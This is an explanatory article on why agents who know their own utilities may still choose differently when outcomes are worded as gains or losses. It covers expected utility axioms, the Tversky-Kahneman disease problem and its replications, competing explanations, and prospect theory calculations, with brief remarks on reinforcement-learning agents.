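# Why an agent that knows its own utility may still choose differently between gains and losses

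## What does knowing your own utility settle, and what does it leave open?

Decision theory is the study of how an agent's beliefs and values should bear on its choices. In expected utility theory, its standard account, an agent ranks its options by the average value of their possible results, weighted by probability. A framing effect is a change in choice when only the description of the options changes. In a gain-loss framing effect, people choose differently when the same results are described as losses rather than as gains. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman brought these effects to wide attention in the early 1980s, and economists, philosophers and AI researchers have studied them since.

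The effects are puzzling because they can occur even when people know what they want. A person may know exactly how much 900 dollars is worth to them and still respond differently to "keep 900 of 1,000" and "lose 100 of 1,000". An ideal maximiser of expected utility that recognised both phrases as 900 dollars would respond the same way to each. The cause must therefore be something other than the person's utilities, and finding it requires an exact account of what a utility function contains.

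### Outcomes, lotteries and expected utility

An outcome is what happens as a result of a choice, however it is described. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on rivals to expected utility, *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), most contemporary decision theorists include in the outcome any fact that matters to the decision-maker. Strictly, then, a monetary outcome is the person's total wealth, not the amount gained or lost.

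A lottery is a list of outcomes with the probability of each, for example 100 dollars with probability 0.5, 300 dollars with probability 0.3 and 200 dollars with probability 0.2. A sure thing is a lottery with a single outcome on its list. A utility function u assigns a number to every outcome, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes. The expected utility of a lottery L is the probability-weighted average of those numbers:

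EU(L) = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ)

Here x₁ to xₙ are the outcomes and p₁ to pₙ are their probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's companion entry on expected utility, *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, gives a simple example. A walker must decide whether to carry an umbrella when the probability of rain is 0.6. Being dry but encumbered has utility 5, getting wet has utility 0, and walking dry with free hands has utility 10. Taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5 and leaving it has 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take it. If the utilities are instead 4, 2 and 8, the order of the outcomes is the same, but taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 4 and leaving it has 4.4, so the walker should leave it. The right choice therefore depends on the relative sizes of the gaps between the utilities as well as on the order of the outcomes.

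Choices between lotteries reveal the relative sizes of the differences between a person's utilities. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, someone prefers a holiday in Cardiff to one in Bangkok, and Bangkok to Amsterdam. They are indifferent between Bangkok for certain and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. If Amsterdam has utility 0 and Cardiff has utility 1, Bangkok must have utility 3/4. If Amsterdam has 1 and Cardiff has 5, Bangkok must have 4, which is also three quarters of the way from Amsterdam to Cardiff. The traveller's preferences don't fix the two end numbers, so whoever measures the utilities has to choose them.

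### The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem

This way of measuring assumes that people value lotteries by their expected utility. In 1944 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern removed that assumption by starting from preferences alone. They showed that if an agent's preferences between lotteries satisfy four axioms, the agent ranks lotteries as if by their expected utility.

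Completeness requires that, for any two lotteries, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Transitivity requires that an agent which likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, also likes A at least as much as C. The usual defence of transitivity is the "money pump" argument, in which an agent whose preferences run in a circle would pay a small sum over a series of trades that leave it holding what it started with. Continuity requires that, whenever B lies between A and C in the ranking, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B. No outcome can then be so bad that the agent would refuse every chance of it, however small. People would presumably cross a street to pick up a ten-dollar bill, accepting a tiny risk of a fatal accident, even though many of them believe they would never gamble their life for ten dollars.

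The independence axiom is the most important and most disputed of the axioms. It requires that, for any lotteries A, B and C and any probability p above zero, the agent rank A against B in the same way as it ranks "A with probability p, otherwise C" against "B with probability p, otherwise C". For example, suppose an agent prefers a sure 900 dollars to a gamble with a 90% chance of 1,000 dollars and a 10% chance of nothing. Someone now offers to toss a coin. If it lands heads, the agent gets the 900 dollars or the gamble, whichever it chose before the toss. If it lands tails, the agent gets a bicycle regardless of its choice. Independence requires the agent to choose the 900 dollars here too, and to do the same if the bicycle is replaced with a million dollars or a broken leg.

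The main argument for the axiom, as Tversky and Kahneman explain in *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions* (1986), is that only one state of the world will come about. If the coin lands tails, the choice made no difference, and if it lands heads, the agent won't get the bicycle. Goods that people consume together can affect each other's value. A diner may prefer red wine to white with steak and white to red with fish, because the wine and the dish are consumed together. An agent gets only one of a lottery's prizes, so one prize cannot improve or spoil another in this way. A critic can reply that a prize one might have had does affect the value of the prize one gets, or that a reasonable agent may care about how widely the possible results are spread. Whether the Allais choices, a common pair of preferences that no utility function can reproduce, are reasonable depends on how this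 disagreement is resolved.

An agent's preferences satisfy the four axioms if and only if the agent always ranks lotteries by the expected value of some utility function. This function is unique apart from the choice of a zero and a unit. The proof of this theorem also needs a technical assumption that a lottery with other lotteries as prizes is equivalent to the one-stage lottery you get by multiplying out the probabilities. For example, a 50% chance of a 50% chance of a bicycle counts as a 25% chance of a bicycle. The assumption therefore already requires that the agent not care whether a risk is described in one step or two.

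Knowing one's own utility means different things on different readings of this result. Constructivists hold that an agent's preferences define its utility function. On that view, an agent that ranks the same outcome differently under two descriptions has no utility function over those outcomes to know. Other philosophers hold that other evidence, such as introspection, can also show how much a person values something. If so, an agent may know its values perfectly and still combine them badly, or by a rule of its own. The puzzle about framing is strongest on this second view, and when an engineer specifies the agent's utilities in advance.

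### Why a utility function contains no gains or losses

Suppose that someone replaces u with a new function v = a·u + b, where a is any positive number and b is any number at all. The probabilities in a lottery add up to one, so the constant b passes through the averaging unchanged:

EU(L) measured by v = a × (EU(L) measured by u) + b

Replacing a utility function u with au + b, where a is positive, multiplies the difference between two lotteries' expected utilities by a, while b cancels out. The sign of the difference stays the same, and so does the ranking. Similarly, Celsius and Fahrenheit have different zeros and units, but both rank any two days in the same order of warmth.

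An experimenter gives 1,000 dollars to an agent with no other wealth. The agent's utility is the square root of the money it ends up with, so each extra dollar adds a little less utility than the one before. It must choose between ending with 900 dollars for certain and a gamble with a 90% chance of ending with 1,000 dollars and a 10% chance of ending with nothing. Both options average 900 dollars. The table gives the utilities on three scales.

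| Scale | Ending with 0 | Ending with 900 (sure option) | Ending with 1,000 | Expected utility of the gamble | Advantage of the sure option |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| u = square root of money | 0 | 30 | 31.62 | 28.46 | 1.54 |
| u − 31.62 | −31.62 | −1.62 | 0 | −3.16 | 1.54 |
| 4u + 1 | 1 | 121 | 127.49 | 114.84 | 6.16 |

The zero point of a utility scale is arbitrary, and so is the sign of any single utility. Every outcome's utility is zero or positive on the square-root scale and zero or negative after the subtraction, but the agent takes the sure 900 dollars in both cases. An observer who read the signs as gains and losses might mistake this one agent for two, one choosing among gains and the other among losses.

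On every utility scale, 900 dollars is still worse than 1,000. Calling the 900 dollars a loss adds that 1,000 is the level to count from, and a utility function over final outcomes includes no such level. Kahneman and Tversky's *Choices, Values, and Frames* (1984) describes the corresponding practice in decision analysis, where an analyst represents a 20-dollar bet on a fair coin as an even chance of moving from present wealth W to W + 20 or to W − 20. Each of these is a state of wealth with its own utility.

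This freedom has limits. Multiplying the utilities by a negative number reverses the ranking, and a change that preserves only the order of the outcomes can alter the advice, as in the umbrella example. The constant must also be added to the utilities, not to the money. Giving the agent another $5,000 would change the outcomes themselves and, with a square-root utility curve, make the agent less cautious about the same gamble.

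### Two descriptions of one lottery

An ideal agent ignores how its options are worded. Suppose it maps each description to a lottery and then ranks the lotteries by expected utility. Let descriptions d and e map to the same lottery L, and let a third option map to lottery M. The agent prefers d to the third option exactly when EU(L) is greater than EU(M), and the same condition determines whether it prefers e, so no third option can rank between d and e. If every option in a gain-worded menu maps to the same lottery as its counterpart in a loss-worded menu, the best options in the two menus are also the same. For example, "keep 900 of 1,000" and "lose 100 of 1,000" both map to ending with 900 dollars, and both have an expected utility of 30.

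Any rule that takes only the lottery as its input would give the same result, so the proof depends on neither independence nor averaging. The result holds even for rules that conflict with independence, such as the philosopher Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility, which passes probabilities through a risk function before combining them with utilities. But the phrase "maps to the same lottery" carries a substantial assumption that the proof does need. This is description invariance, the requirement that preferences should not change when only the description changes.

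Theorists seldom list description invariance among their axioms. Tversky and Kahneman observe that it is "tacitly assumed in the characterization of options", because a model whose objects of choice are lotteries does not include how they were described. They rank the principles behind expected utility by how compelling each is as a standard of rationality. Independence, which they call cancellation, ranks lowest, since many theorists had already rejected it. Transitivity is open to question. Invariance and dominance seem essential to them. Dominance is the principle that one should choose an option that is better in some state of the world and at least as good in all the others. In 1986, even the theorists who gave up independence or transitivity kept invariance, though some philosophers have since argued that a rational agent may care about how options are framed.

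Economists also call the requirement extensionality, a term from logic. Arrow (1981), in *Risk Perception in Psychology and Economics*, illustrates it with a shopper whose income doubles at the same time as every price. The shopper can afford the same baskets of goods as before. Economists confidently conclude that the shopper will buy the same basket, even though the prices and income that describe the budget have changed.

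An agent can make sure it satisfies the requirement by translating every version of a problem into a single standard form before evaluating it. Business teachers give similar advice when they tell students to think in terms of total assets. Kahneman and Tversky remark that this advice is easier to give than to follow, and outside finance the right standard form may be unclear. For example, an official comparing two health programmes could count all deaths, deaths from disease, or only deaths from the disease under study.

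### Where a frame can still enter

Most obviously, an agent that knows the utility of every outcome may still be uncertain which outcome a description refers to. Suppose the agent with the square-root utility understands "keep 900 of 1,000" but suspects that "lose 100 of 1,000" might refer to a further charge on top of one already due. It gives a probability of 0.8 to ending with 900 dollars and 0.2 to ending with 800. The loss wording then has an expected utility of 0.8 × 30 + 0.2 × 28.28 = 29.66. A sure 890 dollars has a utility of 29.83, so the agent will turn it down for "keep 900", which has a utility of 30, but accept it in place of "lose 100". The agent has made no error in its values or its arithmetic, and a clearer explanation of the offer would remove the difference. Other agents have all the information they need but fail to do the calculation that would show the two descriptions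 to be equivalent.

An agent may also value changes rather than final states. It then needs a reference point, the level from which it measures gains and losses, and the wording of a choice can supply one. "Keep 900" suggests a reference point of zero, while "lose 100" suggests 1,000. The agent could know exactly how much it values a gain of 900 and a loss of 100, and the two values could be very different. Prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people choose, starts from the idea that people value changes.

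Wording can also affect the choices of an agent that combines utilities by a rule other than expectation. By the proof above, this doesn't happen if the agent applies the rule to the finished lottery, but it can if the agent applies the rule to the description as it stands. Kahneman and Tversky offered 85 people a game for real money with a 25% chance of reaching a second stage, and asked them to choose in advance between a sure 30 dollars at that stage and an 80% chance of 45 dollars. Of these people, 74% chose the sure 30 dollars. Another 81 people saw the same probabilities multiplied out, as a 25% chance of 30 dollars or a 20% chance of 45 dollars, and only 42% chose the 30 dollars. An expected utility maximiser can ignore the first stage, because it multiplies the difference in expected utility between the options by a quarter without changing which option is better. An agent that gives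 certainty a special weight may choose differently depending on whether it takes the first stage into account.

If an agent's preferences contain ties or gaps, the wording of the options can affect its choice even when it makes no mistake. When two options have equal expected utility, either choice is permissible, and the agent may choose according to the wording. Improving one option by a dollar breaks a tie, but a gap can survive a small improvement. For example, someone may find that neither a military career nor the priesthood is better than the other, and still find this after the military salary rises slightly. Such preferences violate completeness, which many philosophers do not regard as a requirement of rationality. The economist Robert Aumann showed in 1962 that a set of utility functions can represent preferences with such gaps. When the functions in the set rank two options differently,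 the agent prefers neither, and a frame could tip the choice without contradicting any of its preferences.

Training does not necessarily make an artificial agent maximise the utility its designers had in mind. A system trained on human text may have learned to respond differently when the same choice is worded differently. A learning procedure may also respond to whether rewards are positive or negative, even when the sign does not affect which behaviour is best.

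### How an artificial agent usually gets its utility

Designers commonly specify an agent's objective through reinforcement learning, a family of methods in which an agent learns from the numerical consequences of its actions. At each step, the agent uses a rule called a policy to choose an action based on the current state of its environment, and a reward function assigns a number to that step. The return is the sum of the rewards in a run. Designers usually discount later rewards, multiplying a reward t steps ahead by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. An episode is a run that ends, either at a fixed time or when the agent reaches some state. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) calls tasks with no final step "continuing". The return is finite even in continuing tasks if γ is below 1. For example, a reward of 1 at every step adds up to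 10 when γ is 0.9. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, calls the goal of maximising the expected sum of rewards the "maximum expected utility principle", and the terms of reinforcement learning correspond closely to those of expected utility. A complete run is an outcome, its return is the utility of that outcome, and a policy produces a lottery over runs. Adding the same constant to the return of every run therefore doesn't change how policies rank, but adding a constant to the reward at every step can, because longer runs collect it more often.

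## Do people choose differently when the same outcomes are worded as gains or as losses?

People usually take more risks when outcomes are worded as losses than when they are worded as gains, even if the numbers match. The size of this effect depends heavily on the exact wording, and researchers still disagree about whether the two wordings in the best-known experiment mean the same thing.

### The disease problem

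In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981), Tversky and Kahneman asked students at Stanford University and the University of British Columbia to imagine that the United States was preparing for an unusual disease expected to kill 600 people. The students had to choose between two programmes for fighting it, assuming that the stated consequences were exact scientific estimates. One group of 152 read about lives saved, and another group of 155 read about deaths.

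| Wording | Sure programme | Chose it | Risky programme | Chose it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lives saved | 200 people will be saved | 72% | 1/3 chance of saving all 600, 2/3 chance of saving nobody | 28% |
| Deaths | 400 people will die | 22% | 1/3 chance that nobody dies, 2/3 chance that all 600 die | 78% |

Saving 200 of 600 people leaves 400 to die, so the two sure programmes appear to have the same consequences, as do the two risky ones. Yet support for the sure programme was 50 percentage points lower in the second group. Tversky and Kahneman saw the same reversal among university faculty and physicians. Each student answered only one version, so the result shows that the wording changed how many students chose each programme, but not which students would have switched.

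### What expected utility predicts

Let u(n) be the utility of an outcome in which n of the 600 people survive, on a scale where u(0) = 0 and u(600) = 1. The risky programme has an expected utility of 1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 0 = 1/3, so an agent prefers the sure programme if u(200) is greater than 1/3. This holds when each further survivor adds less utility than the one before. With a square-root utility, for example, u(200) is about 0.58. An agent whose utility rises with the square of the number of survivors has u(200) = 1/9 and takes the gamble.

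Expected utility theory allows an agent to prefer either the sure programme or the risky one, but the agent should choose the same programme in both versions. Two randomly formed groups of such agents, each shown a different version, should therefore choose the sure programme at about the same rate.

An agent with linear utility is an exception. Every survivor adds the same utility, so u(200) is exactly 1/3 and the two programmes tie. McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2025) note in *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes* that a framing effect in such an agent would not be irrational.

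The framing effect also appears when the options' expected values differ, so ties cannot explain all of it. In *Risky choice framing with various problem descriptions*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2021) gave 906 Chinese participants a problem about water contamination in which the risky option's expected value was about 0.8, 1 or 1.2 times that of the sure option. An agent with linear utility would choose the option with the higher expected value under either wording, but the framing effect persisted. People could still lack a preference between options that differ by this much, and McKenzie and colleagues argue that such gaps in preferences are common.

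### Forty years of replications

*A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects* (Kühberger, 2023) summarizes the research that followed. Kühberger's 1998 meta-analysis combined more than 200 results from about 30,000 people and found an average effect of d = 0.31. The statistic d measures the difference between two groups in standard deviations, and researchers conventionally call 0.2 small and 0.5 medium. That average included many tasks that differed considerably from the disease problem. In 2018 Steiger and Kühberger repeated and extended the analysis, correcting for studies that may have gone unpublished because they found no effect. The estimate rose to 0.52, which Kühberger takes as a sign that selective publication has not inflated the effect.

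In Kühberger's review, the disease problem has an effect size of about d = 0.60, roughly equivalent to raising the share of people who take the gamble from 36% to 64%. Much of the support comes from large collaborations that published their results regardless of outcome. The Many Labs project, reported in *Investigating Variation in Replicability* (2014), repeated 13 psychological experiments across 36 samples with 6,344 participants in total. Its estimate for the disease problem was also 0.60, only about three fifths of the effect in the 1981 experiment. A survey of more than 100,000 participants from 49 countries during the COVID-19 pandemic found an effect of almost the same size.

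The effect also occurs with different numbers and when something other than human lives is at stake. In 2022 DeKay and colleagues varied what was at stake (human lives, animals, crops or money), multiplied the amounts by factors from 0.1 to 10, and used 13 different probabilities. They also changed the order and layout of the options. The effect averaged about 26 percentage points and persisted across almost all of these changes.

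A framing effect in this sense is a shift in choices, even if the majority does not change sides as it did in 1981. Kühberger gives the example of an experiment in which 10 of 30 people take the sure gain and 3 of 30 take the sure loss. The wording makes a statistically significant difference, but most people gamble in both groups. It is debatable whether such a result supports a theory that predicts caution about gains and risk-taking about losses.

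### A failure to replicate during the pandemic

In *Life-or-Death Framing of Public-Health Policy in a Pandemic*, Gaines (2025) tested whether the effect would survive during a real pandemic. In September and October 2020, 1,000 Americans imagined that they were in charge of pandemic policy for their state, where ending all restrictions would cause 600 deaths a week. They chose between two ways of loosening the rules, with the same numbers and probabilities as in 1981. The sure option was about 5 percentage points more popular under the "save" wording than under the "deaths" wording, a difference that was not statistically significant. Gaines calculated that the data favoured no difference over a difference by about three to one.

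The details of the survey poorly fit the explanation that people think harder about a danger they know. Among the 134 respondents who said that a friend, relative or co-worker had died of COVID-19, 66% chose the sure option under the "save" wording and 46% under the "deaths" wording, a gap of 20 points. The gap was only 6 points among the 353 who reported no such death. The people closest to the danger therefore answered more like the students of 1981, though there were too few of them for a firm conclusion.

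Other researchers also tested the problem during 2020, and Gaines compares the survey's result with 11 of their estimates. Most were at least as large as the Many Labs result, but none was as large as the original experiment's. Whether the question named COVID-19 or left the disease unspecified made little difference.

Gaines had also changed the text slightly. The sure option in the "save" version was to save "200 of those 600 people", which makes the other 400 easier to notice. Gaines doubts that this explains the failure, because the answers differed most from the 1981 results under the "deaths" wording, where the sure option contained no such phrase.

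### What makes the effect smaller

The framing effect shrinks but does not disappear when the same people answer both versions. McKenzie and colleagues gave participants both versions of a slightly modified disease problem, one after the other. Among the just over half who passed a fairly hard comprehension question, 71% chose the sure programme under the gain wording and 55% under the loss wording. About a fifth of those who passed showed a framing effect in their own answers. Some of the others may have repeated their first answer to be consistent, so the wording might still have affected them if they had seen only one version.

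In 2001, James Druckman combined both wordings in a single description, with a sure option under which "200 people will be saved and 400 people will die", and Kühberger reports that the framing effect disappeared. But when Gaines included a similar version in the pandemic survey, the sure option was more popular than under either wording alone. Mentioning both sides therefore doesn't reliably produce a neutral description.

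Kühberger's review also reports that people forced to deliberate tend to show a smaller effect, and that researchers have generally expected a larger one under time pressure. In one experiment it covers, which used both real and hypothetical money, the usual pattern appeared only for larger sums, because participants took the gamble under either wording when the sums were small. According to the review, personality and thinking style do not consistently predict who is susceptible, and skill with numbers makes little difference.

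### Does "200 people" mean exactly 200?

The usual proof that the two wordings are equivalent is the subtraction 600 − 200 = 400. Mandel (2015), in *Communicating numeric quantities in context*, objects that the subtraction works only if readers take each number as exact. In ordinary speech, people often use a number to mean "at least that many". Someone who says "I have 20 dollars" when a friend asks to borrow 20 may well have 25.

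If "200 people will be saved" means at least 200, and "400 people will die" means at least 400, the sure programme is better under the first wording than under the second. A reader might take the gain version to imply 250 survivors on average, and the loss version to imply 450 deaths on average, leaving 150 survivors of the 600. The gamble offers an average of 200 survivors either way. A reader with linear utility will therefore choose the sure programme in the gain version and the gamble in the loss version. This is the pattern from 1981, and it doesn't require a change in values or a mistake in arithmetic.

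Many readers do report such an interpretation. Mandel gave people a similar problem about 600 people in a war-torn region, then asked how they had understood the number in the sure option. They answered "at least" (64%), "exactly" (30%) or "at most" (6%). The framing effect appeared only among the "at least" readers. This is suggestive, but participants explained their reading after choosing, and some may have picked the interpretation that justified their choice. An effect would also have been harder to detect among the "exactly" readers because there were fewer of them.

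The surrounding story can change how people read the numbers. Mandel told another group that only 200 vaccines would be available. In the gain version, 71% read "200" as "at most 200", while in the loss version 64% read "400" as "at least 400". Both readings mean that no more than 200 people survive. An earlier experiment by Jou and colleagues had found no framing effect when the problem included this explanation.

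A more direct test is to add the word "exactly" to the options. *Exactly* (Simmons and Nelson, 2013) describes Mandel's attempt at this, with about 38 people per group. Under the original wording, 58% chose the sure gain and 26% the sure loss. With "exactly", the figures were 59% and 43%. The gap halved, from 32 points to 16, but the groups were too small to rule out chance. Simmons and Nelson repeated the test with about 98 people per group and still found a strong framing effect. Their colleague Uri Simonsohn had also used the word in an annual classroom demonstration. Over two years, with 250 students, 63% chose the sure gain and 25% the sure loss.

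Reading a stated number as "at least" that number may well contribute to the effect for some people, but the effect seems to occur without it too. McKenzie and colleagues add that this reading is implausible in gambles for money, where similar effects occur. Few people offered a sure 500 dollars would expect to receive more.

### What a speaker's choice of words conveys

Two descriptions with the same literal meaning may still give a listener different information, because the listener can often infer why the speaker chose one over the other. Shlomi Sher and Craig McKenzie call this information leakage. In one of their experiments, participants poured half the water from a full cup into an empty one, then were asked to place either a "half-empty" or a "half-full" cup at the edge of the table. They were more likely to choose the cup that had started full when asked for a "half-empty" one.

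People also favour positive descriptions for things they think well of. Participants who had read about an impressive research team were more likely to report its number of successes than those who had read about a weak team. Similarly, a doctor who mentions survival probably thinks the treatment does better than most, so a patient may have good reason to be more encouraged by "85% survive" than by "15% die".

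If people respond to wording because they draw such inferences, the effect should shrink when they already know the background facts. McKenzie and colleagues describe a test of this with a basketball player who either "made 40% of shots" or "missed 60% of shots". Most people valued the player more highly under the first description, but the difference was much smaller among those who knew a lot about basketball and so knew what a typical record is. The same experts showed the usual effect when they judged a medical treatment, so they were not just better at ignoring wording.

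This explanation fits the disease problem less well. A doctor who chooses between "survive" and "die" is describing a single treatment, whereas the disease problem uses the same kind of wording for both programmes. Talk of lives saved may suggest that the speaker is optimistic, but the listener still needs a reason to think the optimism favours the sure programme over the gamble. McKenzie and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has established such a reason, and they know of no adequate evidence that speakers choose between these wordings in a way that would justify the listeners' choices.

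### Incomplete and mismatched options

The original problem also describes its options unevenly. In the gain version, the description of the sure programme mentions the 200 people who will be saved but omits the 400 who will die. In the loss version, it does the reverse. The description of the risky programme always includes both a good and a bad possibility. Readers therefore compare a purely good description with a mixed one in the gain version, and a purely bad description with a mixed one in the loss version.

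The size of the framing effect can depend on which parts of the gamble are described. In 2010 Kühberger and Tanner gave 558 people problems about four environmental threats. Under the standard descriptions, 30% took the gamble in the gain version and 61% in the loss version. When the gain version left out the possibility that nothing would be saved, and the loss version left out the possibility that nothing would be lost, the effect disappeared, with 52% and 48% taking the gamble. When the descriptions included only those possibilities, the gap widened to 23% and 78%. Zhou and colleagues confirmed these findings with 1,119 Chinese participants.

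Prospect theory does not easily explain this result. It assigns a value of zero to saving nobody, so omitting that possibility from the description should not change the gamble's value. According to fuzzy-trace theory, a rival account, people reduce the numbers to their gist. Readers of the standard gain version compare "some people will be saved" with "some or none will be saved", and they choose the programme that doesn't include "none". When the description omits the possibility of saving nobody, both programmes reduce to "some people will be saved", so the contrast disappears.

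DeKay and Dou (2024), in *Risky-Choice Framing Effects Result Partly (but Only Partly) From Mismatched Option Descriptions*, systematically tested different ways of describing the sure option and the gamble. Each option's description can give the good side, the bad side or both, which makes nine combinations under each wording and 18 in all. They scored a description +1 for only the good side, −1 for only the bad side and 0 for both, and predicted that people would gamble more often as the gamble's score rose relative to the sure option's. In the original problem, the gamble's score minus the sure option's is 0 − 1 = −1 for gains and 0 − (−1) = +1 for losses, so the rule predicts the usual effect. When both descriptions are complete, the difference is 0 under either wording and the rule predicts no effect.

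The rule accounted well for the choices of 906 online participants and 521 students, but a framing effect remained even where the gain and loss versions described the same sides of each option. The evidence from fully described options was weak, though, because only 97 people chose between them and the sure option always came first.

In *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete*, DeKay (2026) repeated the experiment with 1,697 American adults and a random order of options. The sample resembled the census on most characteristics but had too many graduates. Each participant made four choices, about a disease, a drought, an investment and a wildfire, all with the same type of description. This time 477 people chose between fully described options. The table gives the share of choices that went to the gamble.

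| Descriptions compared | Gain wording | Loss wording | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original pattern | 23.8% | 47.5% | 23.7 |
| Both options complete | 25.0% | 34.9% | 9.9 |
| Mismatched to enlarge the effect | 11.3% | 82.3% | 71.0 |
| Mismatched to reverse the effect | 62.0% | 20.7% | −41.3 |

The 71-point difference appeared when the gain version paired the good side of the sure option with the bad side of the gamble, and the loss version did the opposite. With the numbers of the original problem, gain readers would compare "200 people are saved" with a 2/3 chance that nobody is saved. Loss readers would compare "400 people die" with a 1/3 chance that nobody dies. The effect reversed when the sides mentioned in the two versions were swapped.

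Complete and matching descriptions reduced the original gap from 23.7 to 9.9 percentage points, a drop of a little under three fifths. The exact fraction is uncertain because only 118 people saw the original pattern of descriptions. The remaining effect is unlikely to be due to chance, since with complete descriptions the odds of taking the gamble were 1.84 times as high under the loss wording (95% confidence interval about 1.3 to 2.5). Across all 18 combinations, which balance the same sides of the options under each wording, the gap was 11.5 points, about half of the original.

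Earlier researchers, including Kühberger and Mandel, had usually found no framing effect with complete descriptions. DeKay points out that these studies typically had fewer than 100 people choosing between such options, so they could easily have missed an effect of this size. Most of them also took place outside the United States, and some used different materials, so sample size may not fully explain the disagreement.

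Even when both versions of the sure option give all the numbers, their wording differs. In the gain version, 200 people are saved and 400 "are not saved", while in the loss version, 200 "do not die" and 400 die. DeKay suggests that the negated phrases are weaker than the plain ones. If "not saved" sounds less bad than "die", and "do not die" sounds less good than "saved", the sure option will seem slightly good in the gain version and slightly bad in the loss version.

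DeKay added this idea to the scoring rule and estimated the strength of the negated phrases from the data. On the scale from −1 to +1, the complete sure option then scored about +0.39 for gains and −0.39 for losses, and the unexplained framing effect almost disappeared. This result calls for some caution because DeKay had not planned this version of the rule in advance, but the rule also outperformed the rival valence and gist models on the two samples from 2024. Differences in how people read the numbers may also explain part of the remaining effect. In Mandel's experiment, 24% of readers still took the number to mean "at least" when the description was complete.

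## How can a reference point turn one set of values into opposite choices?

According to prospect theory, people value changes from a reference point, so they may like a final amount when it is a gain and dislike the same amount when it is a loss. Kahneman and Tversky demonstrated this with two problems in *Prospect Theory* (1979). They asked 70 people to imagine receiving 1,000 Israeli pounds and then choosing between 500 more for certain and a 50% chance of 1,000 more. Another 68 people imagined receiving 2,000 and then choosing between losing 500 for certain and a 50% chance of losing 1,000.

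In both problems, the sure option leaves the person with 1,500 and the gamble leaves them with either 1,000 or 2,000. Yet 84% took the sure option in the gain problem and 69% took the gamble in the loss problem. An agent that maximises expected utility over final wealth would choose the same option both times, whatever its attitude to risk, unless the two options tied.

### From a description to gains and losses

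In prospect theory, people edit a problem before they evaluate it. They count each outcome as a gain or a loss relative to a reference point, and they may also merge identical outcomes, round awkward numbers and drop whatever the options have in common. In the two problems above, the initial payment comes with both options, so people drop it. The gain problem becomes a choice between +500 and an even chance of +1,000, and the loss problem becomes a choice between −500 and an even chance of −1,000. The payment moves the reference point to 1,000 in the gain problem and 2,000 in the loss problem, but doesn't otherwise affect the decision.

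People then evaluate the edited options with a value function v, which assigns a number to each gain or loss. Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, proposed this formula:

v(x) = x^α for gains

v(x) = −λ(−x)^β for losses

They estimated its parameters from the choices of 25 graduate students at Berkeley and Stanford. The median was 0.88 for both exponents and 2.25 for λ. An exponent below 1 means each extra dollar matters less the further it is from the reference point, so the step from losing $100 to losing $200 feels larger than the step from losing $1,100 to losing $1,200. This diminishing sensitivity encourages caution when people choose between gains and risk-taking when they choose between losses. λ measures loss aversion, the extra weight people give to losses. At 2.25, a loss of $100 counts 2.25 times as much as a gain of $100.

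Moving the reference point can reverse a choice because it changes which outcomes fall on the gain side of the curve and which fall on the loss side. Moving the zero of a utility scale doesn't affect choices, because that zero is arbitrary.

### Probability weighting

Prospect theory also replaces each probability with a decision weight. For a single gain with probability p, the 1992 formula is:

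w⁺(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

The formula for losses, w⁻, has the same form with δ in place of γ. The median estimates were 0.61 for γ and 0.69 for δ. With γ at 0.61, a 1% chance of a gain has a weight of about 0.055, a 50% chance about 0.42 and a 99% chance about 0.91. People therefore give too much weight to small probabilities and too little to moderate and large ones.

If an option has several possible gains, the 1992 version applies w⁺ to the probability of doing at least as well as each of them. In a gamble with an even chance of winning 1,000 or 2,000, the 2,000 has a weight of 0.42 and the 1,000 has the remaining 0.58. This removes a problem in the 1979 version, which transformed each probability separately and could rank one option above another that was clearly better.

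Tversky and Kahneman also estimated the sure gain or loss that the students considered equivalent to each of various gambles. The table gives the median amounts for four of the gambles.

| Gamble | Expected value | Equivalent sure amount | Attitude to risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% chance of winning $100 | $95 | $78 | Cautious |
| 5% chance of winning $100 | $5 | $14 | Risk-taking |
| 95% chance of losing $100 | −$95 | −$84 | Risk-taking |
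| 5% chance of losing $100 | −$5 | −$8 | Cautious |

Of the 25 students, 22 showed this fourfold pattern overall. The familiar rule that people take more risks with losses than with gains therefore applies only when the loss is fairly likely. When outcomes are unlikely, people tend to take risks for gains and avoid them for losses, as when they buy both lottery tickets and insurance.

A much larger body of evidence supports the general shapes of both curves. *Meta-Analysis of Risk-Taking Propensities* (Imai, Nunnari and colleagues, 2025) combined 812 estimates from 166 papers and found that the average patterns matched diminishing sensitivity to both outcomes and probabilities.

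### The 1979 problems in numbers

With the 1992 parameters, a gain of 500 has a value of 500^0.88 = 237.2 and a gain of 1,000 has a value of 1,000^0.88 = 436.5. An even chance has a weight of 0.4206 for gains and 0.4540 for losses.

| Problem | Value of the sure option | Value of the gamble | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receive 1,000, then choose between gains | 237.2 | 0.4206 × 436.5 = 183.6 | Sure option |
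| Receive 2,000, then choose between losses | −2.25 × 237.2 = −533.7 | −2.25 × 0.4540 × 436.5 = −445.9 | Gamble |

Both rows use the same value function and parameters, but the preferred options are opposite. The same formulas also give the majority choice in both versions of the disease problem.

Loss aversion has no part in this reversal. The factor of 2.25 multiplies both options in the loss problem, so it cancels. The gamble is better whenever

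−λ × 0.4540 × 1,000^0.88 > −λ × 500^0.88

and dividing both sides by λ leaves a condition that doesn't contain λ. A person with λ = 1, who weighs losses and gains equally, would make the same two choices, as would a person with λ = 5.

The curvature of the value function alone produces the reversal. If people used the true probability of 0.5, the gamble in the gain problem would be worth 218.3, still less than the sure option's 237.2. In the loss problem, both values would be multiplied by −λ, so the gamble would still be better. With a straight value function (an exponent of 1) and true probabilities, the options would tie in both problems for any λ.

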